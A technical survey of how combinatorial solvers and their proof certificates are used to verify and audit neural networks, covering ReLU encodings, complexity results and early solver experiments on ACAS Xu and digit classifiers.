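# Using combinatorial solvers and their proof certificates to audit neural networks

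## Solvers, queries and certificates

Neural network verification uses automated reasoning to decide whether a trained network has a stated property on every input in some region. Much of the work relies on combinatorial solvers, which are general-purpose programs that search a very large set of possible assignments for one that meets a list of constraints, or establish that none exists. Some solvers also output a proof that a much smaller program can check, so an auditor doesn't need to trust the solver or whoever ran it.

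### Networks and the limits of testing

The networks are functions from one list of numbers to another, with neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum b through an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the ReLU, max(0, b), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A ReLU neuron is active when b is positive and inactive otherwise. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

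Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie between -1 and 1, and all biases are zero:

- b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 - x2
- f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f1 + f2

With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = -1, the sums are b1 = -0.5 and b2 = 1.5, so the first neuron is inactive, the second is active, and y = 1.5. Suppose someone wants to verify that y stays below 2.5 for every allowed input. Testing ten thousand inputs will find no violation, but it leaves infinitely many untested.

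Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs in software but cannot establish that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* attributes an exception to the same essay. If a program has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them is a proof. A network running on a computer technically falls under this exception, because a computer can store only finitely many different numbers, but testing every input is impractical. Five 32-bit inputs already allow 2^160 combinations, roughly 10^48.

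The ACAS Xu networks, the field's oldest benchmark, are 45 networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each. They advise an unmanned aircraft whether and how to turn to avoid a collision. Engineers explored them as a replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Earlier certification work on the collision avoidance system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, judged that insufficient to show that the networks have no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

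A network that passes every test can, in principle, be arbitrarily wrong at an untested point. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can represent any function on n points in d dimensions. So for any n tests and one further point, some network with 2(n + 1) + d weights gives the right answer on every test and a disastrous one on the extra point. The theorem doesn't address which weights training tends to find, so it is not evidence that ordinary networks behave this way. But it does mean that a clean test record alone cannot show that a network has no bad inputs.

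### SAT, SMT, MILP and model counting

A SAT solver decides whether any assignment of true/false values to a formula's variables makes the formula true. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) gives a small example, (p or not q) and (q or not p), which is satisfiable because it holds when both variables are true. The four clauses (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y) cannot all be satisfied together, because each excludes a different one of the four possible assignments.

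A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver with reasoning about some theory, such as linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Suppose x and y lie between -1 and 1, and the query is whether x + y ≥ 3 or x - y ≥ 3 can hold. The SAT part treats this as "A or B" and tries A first. The arithmetic part rejects A because x + y is at most 2. The SAT part then tries B, which the arithmetic part rejects because x - y is also at most 2. No options remain, so the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable.

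Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) means optimising a linear function under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. For example, if x and y must each be 0 or 1 and 2x + 2y ≤ 3, the largest possible value of x + y is 1. If x and y can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the maximum rises to 1.5, and the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. Whole-number variables are useful for networks because a variable that is 0 or 1 can represent whether a neuron is inactive or active.

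Model counting computes how many solutions a formula has. Zhang and colleagues' formula has two, one with both variables true and one with both false. In weighted model counting, each assignment carries a weight, such as a probability. If p is true with probability 0.9 and q, independently, with probability 0.2, the weighted count is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, which is the probability that the formula is true. Over real-valued inputs, the count becomes a volume. In the example network, y exceeds 1.5 on exactly 9/64 of the input square, about 14 percent, whereas a SAT or SMT solver would report only that such inputs exist. Most researchers believe counting solutions is considerably harder than deciding whether one exists.

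### Queries and properties

All of these programs need a precisely stated property, usually of the form "for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x))", where f is the network, P describes the allowed inputs and Q the acceptable outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that a verifier checks such a property by searching for a counterexample, an x that satisfies P while f(x) violates Q. A query therefore consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and the *negation* of the property to be proved. An answer of sat means that a counterexample exists, while unsat means that there is none and the property holds.

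The reversal confuses newcomers because "satisfiable" sounds like good news but here means that the network has failed. For the example network, the query is whether any x1 and x2 in [-1, 1] give y ≥ 2.5, and the answer is unsat. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 changes the answer to sat, with the counterexample x1 = x2 = 1, where y = 2.

Researchers write their queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB, which keeps the network in a separate file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the language in *VNN-LIB 2.0* because its first version had no formal meaning and no way to state what kind of numbers a solver should assume. The conditions on inputs and outputs are nearly always linear, which limits what a query can express. A query can state that "the output for this advisory is never the lowest", but someone would have to turn "the network is never misleading" into inequalities first.

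Researchers check local robustness more often than any other property. A classifier, which is a network that assigns each input a label, is locally robust at an input x0 with radius δ if every input within distance δ of x0 gets the same label as x0. Distance is often the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image, δ limits how much each pixel may change. The query is to find an input within that distance that gets a different label. The property fits in one line of mathematics, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that writing it out for a small image takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

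A global property covers a whole region of inputs, or all of them, with no single reference point. One ACAS Xu property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers many distances and speeds, and an aviation engineer would recognise it as a safety requirement.

A classifier is globally robust if no small change to any input alters its label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that no classifier on real-valued inputs can be globally robust unless it gives every input the same label. On a straight line between two inputs with different labels, the label must change somewhere, and at that point an arbitrarily small step alters it. In the paper's example, a one-input classifier switches label at about 0.6946. It is robust to changes smaller than about 0.0054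 at the training point 0.7, but has no such margin at the switching point.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that efforts to certify robustness are bound to fail. This seems right for claims of robustness at every input, but too strong for local claims. A proof of robustness at 0.7 still holds at 0.7, but it doesn't carry over to points nobody checked, so the choice of points matters a lot. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) offer a looser global definition, which requires any two inputs within δ of each other to receive scores that differ by less than some ε. This allows the label to change at a boundary and forbids only sudden jumps in the scores. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a small difference in scores can still flip the label, which is often what people care about. The looser definition also takes more computation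 to check, because the query needs two copies of the network.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that answers queries about neural networks. A sound verifier never returns unsat when a counterexample exists, so it never declares a false property to hold. A complete verifier settles every query given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) warns that usage of these terms varies. Neither term means much alone. For example, a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound.

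*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes a trade-off between completeness and speed. Methods that encode the network exactly are sound and complete but scale poorly to large networks, while methods that overestimate the range of possible outputs are sound and fast but raise false alarms. A quick estimate raises a false alarm on the example network. Because f1 and f2 can each reach 2, the estimate puts y at 4 or less, which is too loose to prove y < 2.5. In fact, f1 and f2 never reach 2 together, and y never exceeds 2. Many current tools combine the two approaches by using quick estimates first and splitting the problem into cases, wherever the estimates are too loose.

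Soundness nearly always concerns the network as a function on exact real numbers, whereas deployed networks round. A verifier that is sound for the exact function can therefore be wrong about the deployed network. Szász and colleagues point out that in single-precision arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 - 2^24 comes to 0, and that the order of the operations can change a result.

### Why "unsat" needs a certificate

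A sat answer is easier to trust than an unsat answer. When a verifier returns sat, it supplies a counterexample, and anyone can run that input through the network and check the output, however the verifier found the counterexample.

Even this check can be unreliable near the boundary of a property, where rounding can decide the outcome. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, used to accept counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance. This changed the question being asked, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both would count as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a stricter rule. The organisers run each submitted input in a fixed software environment, and only an exact violation counts against a tool that answered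 unsat. A counterexample whose output misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but it doesn't count as a refutation. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, because it can produce a counterexample to check.

Verifiers normally give no evidence for an unsat answer, even though it is a claim about infinitely many inputs and may rest on hours of search by a large program. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, observe that verifiers are as prone to errors as other software, and that rounding errors can build up as they repeatedly manipulate large numbers of floating-point equations. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, report that these tools exceed 20,000 lines of code and write that "unsat has no evidence". Safety cases depend on unsat answers,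 so a false one can put a faulty network into service, which is much worse than the time lost to a false sat.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a certifying algorithm as one that returns, with each output, a witness that the specific output is correct. A separate checker reads the input, the output and the witness, and accepts or rejects. A solver's witness is called a certificate. It records the reasoning behind the answer so that an independent program, the proof checker, can confirm the answer without repeating the search.

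For the example network, a certificate that y < 2.5 could consist of four lines:

- both neurons active: y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2 × x1, which is at most 2
- only the first active: y = x1 + x2, at most 2
- only the second active: y = x1 - x2, at most 2
- neither active: y = 0

The checker has to confirm that the four cases cover every possibility and that the arithmetic in each is right. This check doesn't depend on how the solver chose its cases or whether the solver has bugs elsewhere. Real networks can require many thousands of cases, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) treats the size of certificates as a main obstacle to using them.

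A checker can have bugs too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) found defects in three proof checkers and five general-purpose solvers, including wrong "unsatisfiable" answers from the widely used SMT solver z3. Because a checker does no searching, it can be small enough for someone to prove it correct in a theorem prover, which makes it a verified checker. Even with a verified checker, a rejected certificate proves nothing about the network. The property may still hold, and the certificate may be broken or use a step that the checker doesn't support.

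### Three questions and the evidence on them

The value of these methods to someone auditing an AI system depends on scale, trust and oversight. Scale is how large a network the methods can handle, and for what sort of property. Trust is how far an auditor can rely on an answer, with or without a certificate, and what exactly the certificate covers. Oversight depends on whether people can state what they want to know precisely enough for a solver to check. Engineers can write some properties of a collision-avoidance network as inequalities, but it is far from obvious that they can do the same for what people want to know about a language model.

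The evidence on these questions comes in several kinds. Theorems establish what is possible and how bad the worst case gets, though solvers often do much better than the worst case. Solver experiments show how one tool performed on networks usually chosen by its developers. Shared benchmarks allow fairer comparison, but only on the problems that people submit. Counting studies measure how often a network breaks a property under an assumed distribution of inputs. Tests of the verifiers themselves, with planted errors or adversarial networks, can reveal that a tool is unsound but, as Dijkstra observed of testing in general, can't prove the absence of bugs. Certificate experiments measure the resources needed to write and check proofs. Reports from use describe what organisations tried, but often give little detail and come from people with some interest in a good result. Arguments about AI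 oversight are mostly proposals, and they depend on whether the properties they need can be written as queries that solvers can answer.

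## How a network becomes constraints, and what theory says about the cost

Solvers accept constraints, so answering a query starts with translating the network into them. Most of it translates directly, because each sum b is a linear equation in the values of the previous layer. The exception is the ReLU, whose graph bends at zero, because linear constraints alone can't describe a bent line. Encodings differ mainly in how they handle the bend, which accounts for nearly all the computation in verification.

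### The integer programming encoding

In the MILP encoding, each ReLU neuron gets an extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1. Suppose b lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u × a
- f ≤ b - l × (1 - a)

If a = 0, then f ≤ u × a and f ≥ 0 force f = 0, and f ≥ b then gives b ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes f ≤ b - l, which holds anyway because b is never below l. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes f ≤ b, so f = b, and f ≥ 0 then gives b ≥ 0. So a records whether the neuron is active. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, prove the equivalence and give a similar encoding for units that output the largest of several values.

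In the example network, both sums lie between -2 and 2. The first neuron becomes f1 ≥ 0, f1 ≥ b1, f1 ≤ 2 × a1 and f1 ≤ b1 + 2 × (1 - a1), and the second neuron's constraints have the same form. The query also contains the equations for b1 and b2, the limits on x1 and x2, and the negated property f1 + f2 ≥ 2.5.

Some neurons, called stable, need no extra variable. If l is zero or more, the neuron is active on the whole input region and f = b. If u is zero or less, f = 0. Only unstable neurons, with l below zero and u above it, need one. Shrinking the input region tends to make more neurons stable, which is one reason local robustness queries are often easier than global ones. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, still applies this encoding to smaller networks.

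### Why loose bounds make this slow

A MILP solver typically begins by letting every a take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the query into a linear program. This relaxation allows all of the real network's behaviors and some others. If even the relaxed problem has no solution, the answer is unsat. Otherwise the solver picks an a with a fractional value and tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

When a is free to vary, the two upper limits on f are least restrictive when they are equal, at a = (b - l)/(u - l). This leaves a single upper limit, f ≤ u × (b - l)/(u - l). Together with f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, it confines the point (b, f) to a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so this is called the triangle relaxation. It goes back to *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a linear approximation of the whole network and used a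 SAT solver to choose which neurons are active. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes the resulting tool, Planet.

On the example network, interval bounds, the quick estimate used earlier, give only y ≤ 4. The triangle relaxation gives f1 ≤ (b1 + 2)/2 and f2 ≤ (b2 + 2)/2. Adding these and using b1 + b2 = 2 × x1 gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. This bound is tighter but doesn't prove y < 2.5. The relaxed problem reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where the constraints allow f1 = f2 = 1.5 but the real neurons both output 1.

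Now suppose the only known bounds on b1 and b2 are -1000 and 1000. The four inequalities are still exact when a is 0 or 1, so the final answer doesn't change. But the relaxed upper limit becomes f ≤ (b + 1000)/2, and the bound on y rises to 1001. This relaxation rules out almost nothing, so the solver has to try far more combinations of 0 and 1. A wide range for one neuron also widens the ranges in every later layer. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their separate limits l and u with a single symmetric limit, their verifier took over a thousand times as long.

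Solving a linear program for each neuron gives tighter bounds than interval arithmetic but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues therefore run interval arithmetic first and solve linear programs only for neurons that still look unstable, since tightening the bounds on a stable neuron is useless.

The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only the range of b. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver can do better by also using the fact that b is a sum of inputs. In the example network, x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least -1, so f1 is at most x2 + 1. Similarly, f2 is at most 1 - x2. Adding the two inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which proves the property without case distinctions. But a neuron with many inputs has a very large number of such inequalities, so a solver has to select which ones to add.

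### Case splits and lazy splitting

An SMT solver can express a ReLU with input b and output f as a choice: either b ≥ 0 and f = b, or b ≤ 0 and f = 0. With n neurons there are up to 2^n combinations of these choices, or about 10^90 for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues saw this growth in practice as well as in theory, and designed Reluplex to postpone the choices for as long as possible.

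Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a value. These values always satisfy the equations but may fall outside the variables' upper and lower limits, and the algorithm repairs one violation at a time. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable in its equation can be adjusted to bring it back, the constraints contradict each other. Reluplex also lets f and b temporarily violate the ReLU constraint between them, and repairs that in the same way.

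Suppose the query on the example network is y ≥ 1.5, which does have a solution. One possible run is:

1. All values start at 0. Because y has to reach 1.5, Reluplex raises f1 to 1.5.
2. Now f1 is 1.5 but b1 is 0, so Reluplex raises b1 to 1.5. This pushes x1 to 1.5, above its limit, so x1 drops back to 1 and x2 rises to 0.5.
3. These inputs make b2 equal to 0.5 while f2 is still 0. Raising f2 to 0.5 brings y to 2, and every constraint holds.

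The run ends with the counterexample x1 = 1, x2 = 0.5 and never has to choose whether a neuron is active.

On the original query, y ≥ 2.5, repairs can't succeed, so Reluplex eventually has to split. It splits on a neuron after repairing it five times, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. Each split adds a constraint, which may tighten the bounds on other neurons and make them stable. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled all the others. Reluplex also identifies which split caused a contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three without trying their alternatives.

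The splits form a search tree. For the example network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the tree is small:

- **f1 inactive:** f1 = 0, so y = f2, which is at most 2. This contradicts y ≥ 2.5 and closes the case.
- **f1 active:** y = x1 + x2 + f2. The triangle relaxation of f2 still allows y = 3, so the solver splits again.
  - **f2 active:** y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) = 2 × x1, at most 2. Closed.
  - **f2 inactive:** y = x1 + x2, at most 2. Closed.

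The proof needs three closed cases instead of all four possible combinations, because interval bounds were enough when f1 was inactive. The savings on larger networks come from the same effect. In a network with 300 unstable neurons, a branch that closes after 10 splits rules out 2^290 combinations at once.

### Binarized and quantized networks

Binarized networks suit SAT solvers because their weights and activations take only the values +1 and -1. The product of a weight and an input is +1 if the two agree and -1 if they differ. If m of a neuron's n inputs agree with their weights, the sum is m - (n - m), or 2m - n. The neuron's output therefore depends only on whether m reaches some threshold k, which gives a constraint of the form "at least k of n".

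For example, take a neuron with weights +1, -1 and +1 and no bias. It outputs +1 when at least two of the statements "x1", "not x2" and "x3" are true. Three clauses express this condition: (x1 or not x2), (x1 or x3) and (not x2 or x3). A complete encoding also needs clauses that make the output -1 when fewer than two of the statements are true.

Listing clauses this way is impractical for larger neurons. "At least 51 of 100" needs one clause for every set of 50 statements, or about 10^29 clauses. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses sequential counters, which introduce new variables r(i, j) meaning "at least j of the first i statements are true". r(i, j) is true if r(i - 1, j) is true, or if statement i and r(i - 1, j - 1) are both true. The same neuron then needs about 5,100 new variables and a few clauses for each.

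*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) uses another translation, based on circuits that sort the true statements to one end. It is designed so that each input extends to only one setting of the new variables. If an input extended to two, a model counter would count it twice. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) avoids the translation by using MiniSatCS, a SAT solver that handles "at least k of n" constraints directly.

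Quantized networks store their numbers as integers of a fixed width, such as 8 bits. Solvers can model them with bit-vector formulas, which treat each number as a string of bits and reproduce the computer's arithmetic, including overflow. For example, in signed 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, 100 + 100 is -56, both on the computer and in the formula. This removes the mismatch between real-number proofs and rounded computation, at least for the arithmetic that the formula describes. However, every addition and multiplication becomes many small logical constraints, and the solver can no longer use simple linear equations.

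### Why deciding a query is NP-complete

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. NP contains the yes/no problems for which every yes answer has a short witness that a program can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the size of the problem. If the question is whether a logical formula can be true, the witness is an assignment of values to its variables that makes it true. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists.

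Katz and colleagues argued that ReLU queries are NP-complete by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 - x, and a clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes 1 - ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3). This equals 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output y is the sum of these clause values, so a formula with m clauses is satisfiable exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s to the inputs gives y = m.

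The formula (x0 or x1 or x2) and (not x0 or x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) has three clauses. Setting x1 and x2 to 1 and the others to 0 gives y = 3, so this assignment satisfies the formula. Setting x0 and x2 to 1 and the others to 0 does not satisfy it, because the middle clause contributes 0 and y = 2.

Network inputs, however, can also be fractions. If every input is 0.5, the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1 and every formula looks satisfiable. Katz and colleagues added a small gadget to each input to exclude such values, but *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) shows that the gadget accepts every input between 0 and 1. The paper replaces it with ReLU(1/2 - x) + ReLU(x - 1/2) - 1/2, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1.

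They also found a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the witness, without showing that its coordinates can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of the active neurons as the witness. Once that list is fixed, the query is a linear program, which a solver can check in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP as Katz and colleagues claimed. A standard theorem about linear programs also gives the missing limit on the number of digits.

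The repaired proof implies that queries are easy when a network has at most k ReLU neurons, for small fixed k, because there are at most 2^k linear programs to solve. It also implies that hardness doesn't require depth. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), the conference version of the same work, had already shown that one hidden layer is enough. To see why, let y be the sum of |x - 1/2| over all n inputs, minus ReLU(1 - q1 - q2 - q3) for each clause. With inputs between 0 and 1, y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. Since |x - 1/2| equals ReLU(x - 1/2) + ReLU(1/2 - x), a single hidden layer can compute y.

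### Few inputs, narrow layers and noisy weights

Shallow networks with few inputs are easier to verify. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons, the input space divides into at most about n^(h × d) regions on which the network is linear. An algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program on each. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The exponent in the running time then has to grow with the number of inputs even at a fixed depth, and with depth even for a fixed number of inputs. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the bound is around 10^51 regions, which is far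 below the 10^90 on/off patterns of its 300 neurons but still much too large to enumerate.

The problem can be hard even when a deep network has only one input. According to *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026), it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer can output exactly 0. Plotting the function doesn't solve the problem, because the graph can have so many straight pieces that a plot would miss almost all of them. For example, the function 2 × ReLU(x) - 4 × ReLU(x - 1/2) folds the interval in half, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0. Applying this fold 50 times in a row takes 100 neurons and produces 2^50 pieces, around 10^15.

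*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even estimating the worst-case output of such a narrow network to within any error below 1/4 is NP-hard. The paper also covers networks that repeatedly receive their own output as input, as a controller in a feedback loop might. With no limit on the number of repetitions, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

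These hard networks come from formulas, and their weights have convenient values such as exactly 1/2. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the difficulty doesn't depend on such values and remains after a little random noise is added, assuming that fast randomised algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems. The proof starts from formulas in which either all m clauses can hold together or at least a tenth of them fail under every assignment. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that can hold together, so the two kinds differ by at least m/30 in maximum output.

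Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2^-11 (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias changes the answer with probability at most e^(-m/8). The total effect of the noise and the gap both grow with m, but the gap is larger. A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore also solve the original formulas.

### Counting, bit-vectors and transformers

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting counterexamples is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems of counting the witnesses of an NP problem, and it is at least as hard as NP because the count shows whether any witness exists. The proof translates 3-SAT in a way that preserves the number of solutions. This translation follows the construction of Katz and colleagues, so it needs the repaired gadget, which leaves exactly one counterexample for each satisfying assignment.

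Those counterexamples are isolated points with zero volume, so the proof needs a small change to cover volumes of real-valued inputs. The network first passes each input through a steep ramp that outputs 0 below 1/2 and 1 above it, except in a very thin strip around 1/2. Each satisfying assignment of n variables then occupies almost exactly 1/2^n of the input cube. Multiplying the total volume by 2^n and rounding gives the number of satisfying assignments, so computing the volume exactly is at least as hard as counting them.

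For quantized networks, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that verification with bit-vector specifications is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes NP and is probably much larger. The result suggests that quantized networks are harder to verify than real-valued ones, but it relies on a logic that writes the width of numbers in binary, so a short query can refer to numbers with exponentially many bits. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, a counterexample is short and easy to check, and the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why tools struggle with ordinary 8-bit networks. A likelier explanation is that bit-level formulas hide the linear structure that makes ReLU queries manageable.

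Results for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are worse. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether any input makes a transformer encoder, which reads its whole input at once, produce an accepting output. The problem is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them. It becomes decidable with fixed-width arithmetic, but some cases are NEXPTIME-hard, so even a witness may be exponentially long.

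The question is decidable in principle for a deployed model because its input length is limited. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100,000 tokens allow about 10^470,000 full-length inputs, so decidability is of little practical help.

### Why some certificates must be long

Unsat answers are hard to certify because the definition of NP guarantees a short witness for a "yes" answer (sat) but not for a "no" answer (unsat). Problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses form the class coNP. Deciding whether a property holds for every input is coNP-complete. It belongs to coNP because a counterexample is a short witness that the property fails.

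If NP and coNP differ, as most researchers think, then no certificate format that can be checked in polynomial time has polynomial-length certificates for every unsat query. Suppose one did. Then every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula would also have a short proof, consisting of its translation into a network query and the certificate for that query, so NP would equal coNP. Isac and colleagues make this point about their own certificates, but it applies to any format.

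Certificates for useful queries may still be short. A certificate based on case splits gives a short list of multipliers for each closed case to prove the contradiction, so its length depends mainly on how many cases the solver needed. It also depends on which reasoning steps the checker accepts. The example network needs three cases if the checker accepts only case splits and simple bounds. If it also accepts f1 ≤ x2 + 1 and f2 ≤ 1 - x2, the proof is a single addition. Stronger rules can make certificates much shorter, but they also make the checker more complicated and so more likely to contain errors.

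### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

Complexity theorems describe how the required computation grows across a family of queries, but they don't determine how hard any particular query is. Soltanalian states that the noise theorem doesn't predict running times on trained networks. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast methods for networks with few unstable neurons or with margins that training happens to produce.

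There is good evidence that training strongly affects how hard a network is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues verified a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained for provable robustness. It had 4,804 ReLUs, of which about 121 were unstable in an average query. In principle that allows 2^121 cases, more than 10^36, but their solver explored fewer than two nodes of the search tree on average, because the relaxation usually settled the query by itself. A network with the same architecture but a different training method had about 546 unstable neurons and took far longer to verify, so the total number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty.

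No current theorem explains which training methods produce networks that are easy to verify, so only experiments can show how far the methods extend. Worst cases matter more when the developer has a reason to avoid scrutiny. Someone could deliberately build a hard formula into part of a network so that verifiers run out of time, and Soltanalian's result suggests that an auditor couldn't rely on small random changes to the weights to make the network easier to verify. If a verifier times out, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether the network is hard to verify by accident or by design.

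## Early solver experiments on small networks

In 2010 a solver could verify a network with three hidden neurons, and by 2017 another had resolved nearly every query on a network with more than 100,000. Most of the evidence from that period comes from research teams testing their own tools, often on networks they had trained.

### General SMT solvers

In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one of the earliest experiments. Their three-neuron network took the angles of a robot arm's six joints and predicted the position of its tip. They wanted to prove that the prediction always stayed within a safe region.

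The network used a smooth activation function, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. Pulina and Tacchella therefore built an approximation whose possible outputs included all those of the real network, and used the solver HySAT to search it for an unsafe output. If there was none, the real network was safe too. If HySAT found one, they ran the input that produced it through the real network. When the real output was safe, they tightened the approximation and tried again.

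The proof showed that the network was safe, but the safety property wasn't very demanding. *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) points out that clipping an output is enough to keep it within fixed limits, and that the robot arm's position can be calculated from its joint angles using geometry, without machine learning.

In *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, Pulina and Tacchella (2011) compared the leading SMT solvers of the time and found that neural network safety queries were hard for them. They extended the comparison the following year in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*. According to Katz and colleagues, the largest networks Pulina and Tacchella could handle had 20 hidden neurons.

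General SMT solvers still fail on networks of modest size. *Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which cvc5, a current SMT solver, solved no ACAS Xu queries in two hours.

### Planet

The two best-known tools of 2017, Planet and Reluplex, did better because their developers built knowledge of ReLUs into the solver. Rüdiger Ehlers tested Planet on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network had 40 linear neurons, a layer of units that each output the largest of four values, and 21 ReLU neurons. For each of 100 situations, Ehlers searched for the largest change to the inputs that left the prediction unchanged. These searches produced 500 queries, each limited to one hour.

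Ehlers also gave these queries to the SMT solver Yices and the commercial MILP solver Gurobi, but both were too slow to be practical. When he added Planet's linear bounds to the queries, Gurobi became slightly faster than Planet on most of them. This suggests that Planet's advantage came more from its bounds than from its specialised search.

A second test used a handwritten-digit classifier with 1,341 nodes and a four-hour limit. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* describes a search for an image whose score for "2" exceeds its score for every other digit by a set margin. Planet found an image for a margin of 20 in 4 minutes and one for 30 in 33 minutes. It timed out at 35, but took 5 minutes to prove that no image reaches a margin of 50. In robustness queries, Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the inner pixels of one "3" by up to 8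 percent could not make the network classify it as a "4", but it timed out at 12 percent.

When Planet finds that a combination of active and inactive neurons is impossible, it looks for the few neurons responsible and records a clause that rules out the same conflict elsewhere in the search. Some current verifiers, including Picid, still learn clauses from conflicts. Planet has to solve a series of linear programs to find a short clause, whereas Picid extracts its clauses from proofs it already produces. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) notes that Planet has no rule for deciding which neuron to split on next.

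### Reluplex on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Some properties applied to nearly all 45 networks and others to only one. "Clear" means the advisory "clear of conflict". Times are totals over the networks that Reluplex settled.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
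| 2. Same situation: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | all proved | 8 hours |
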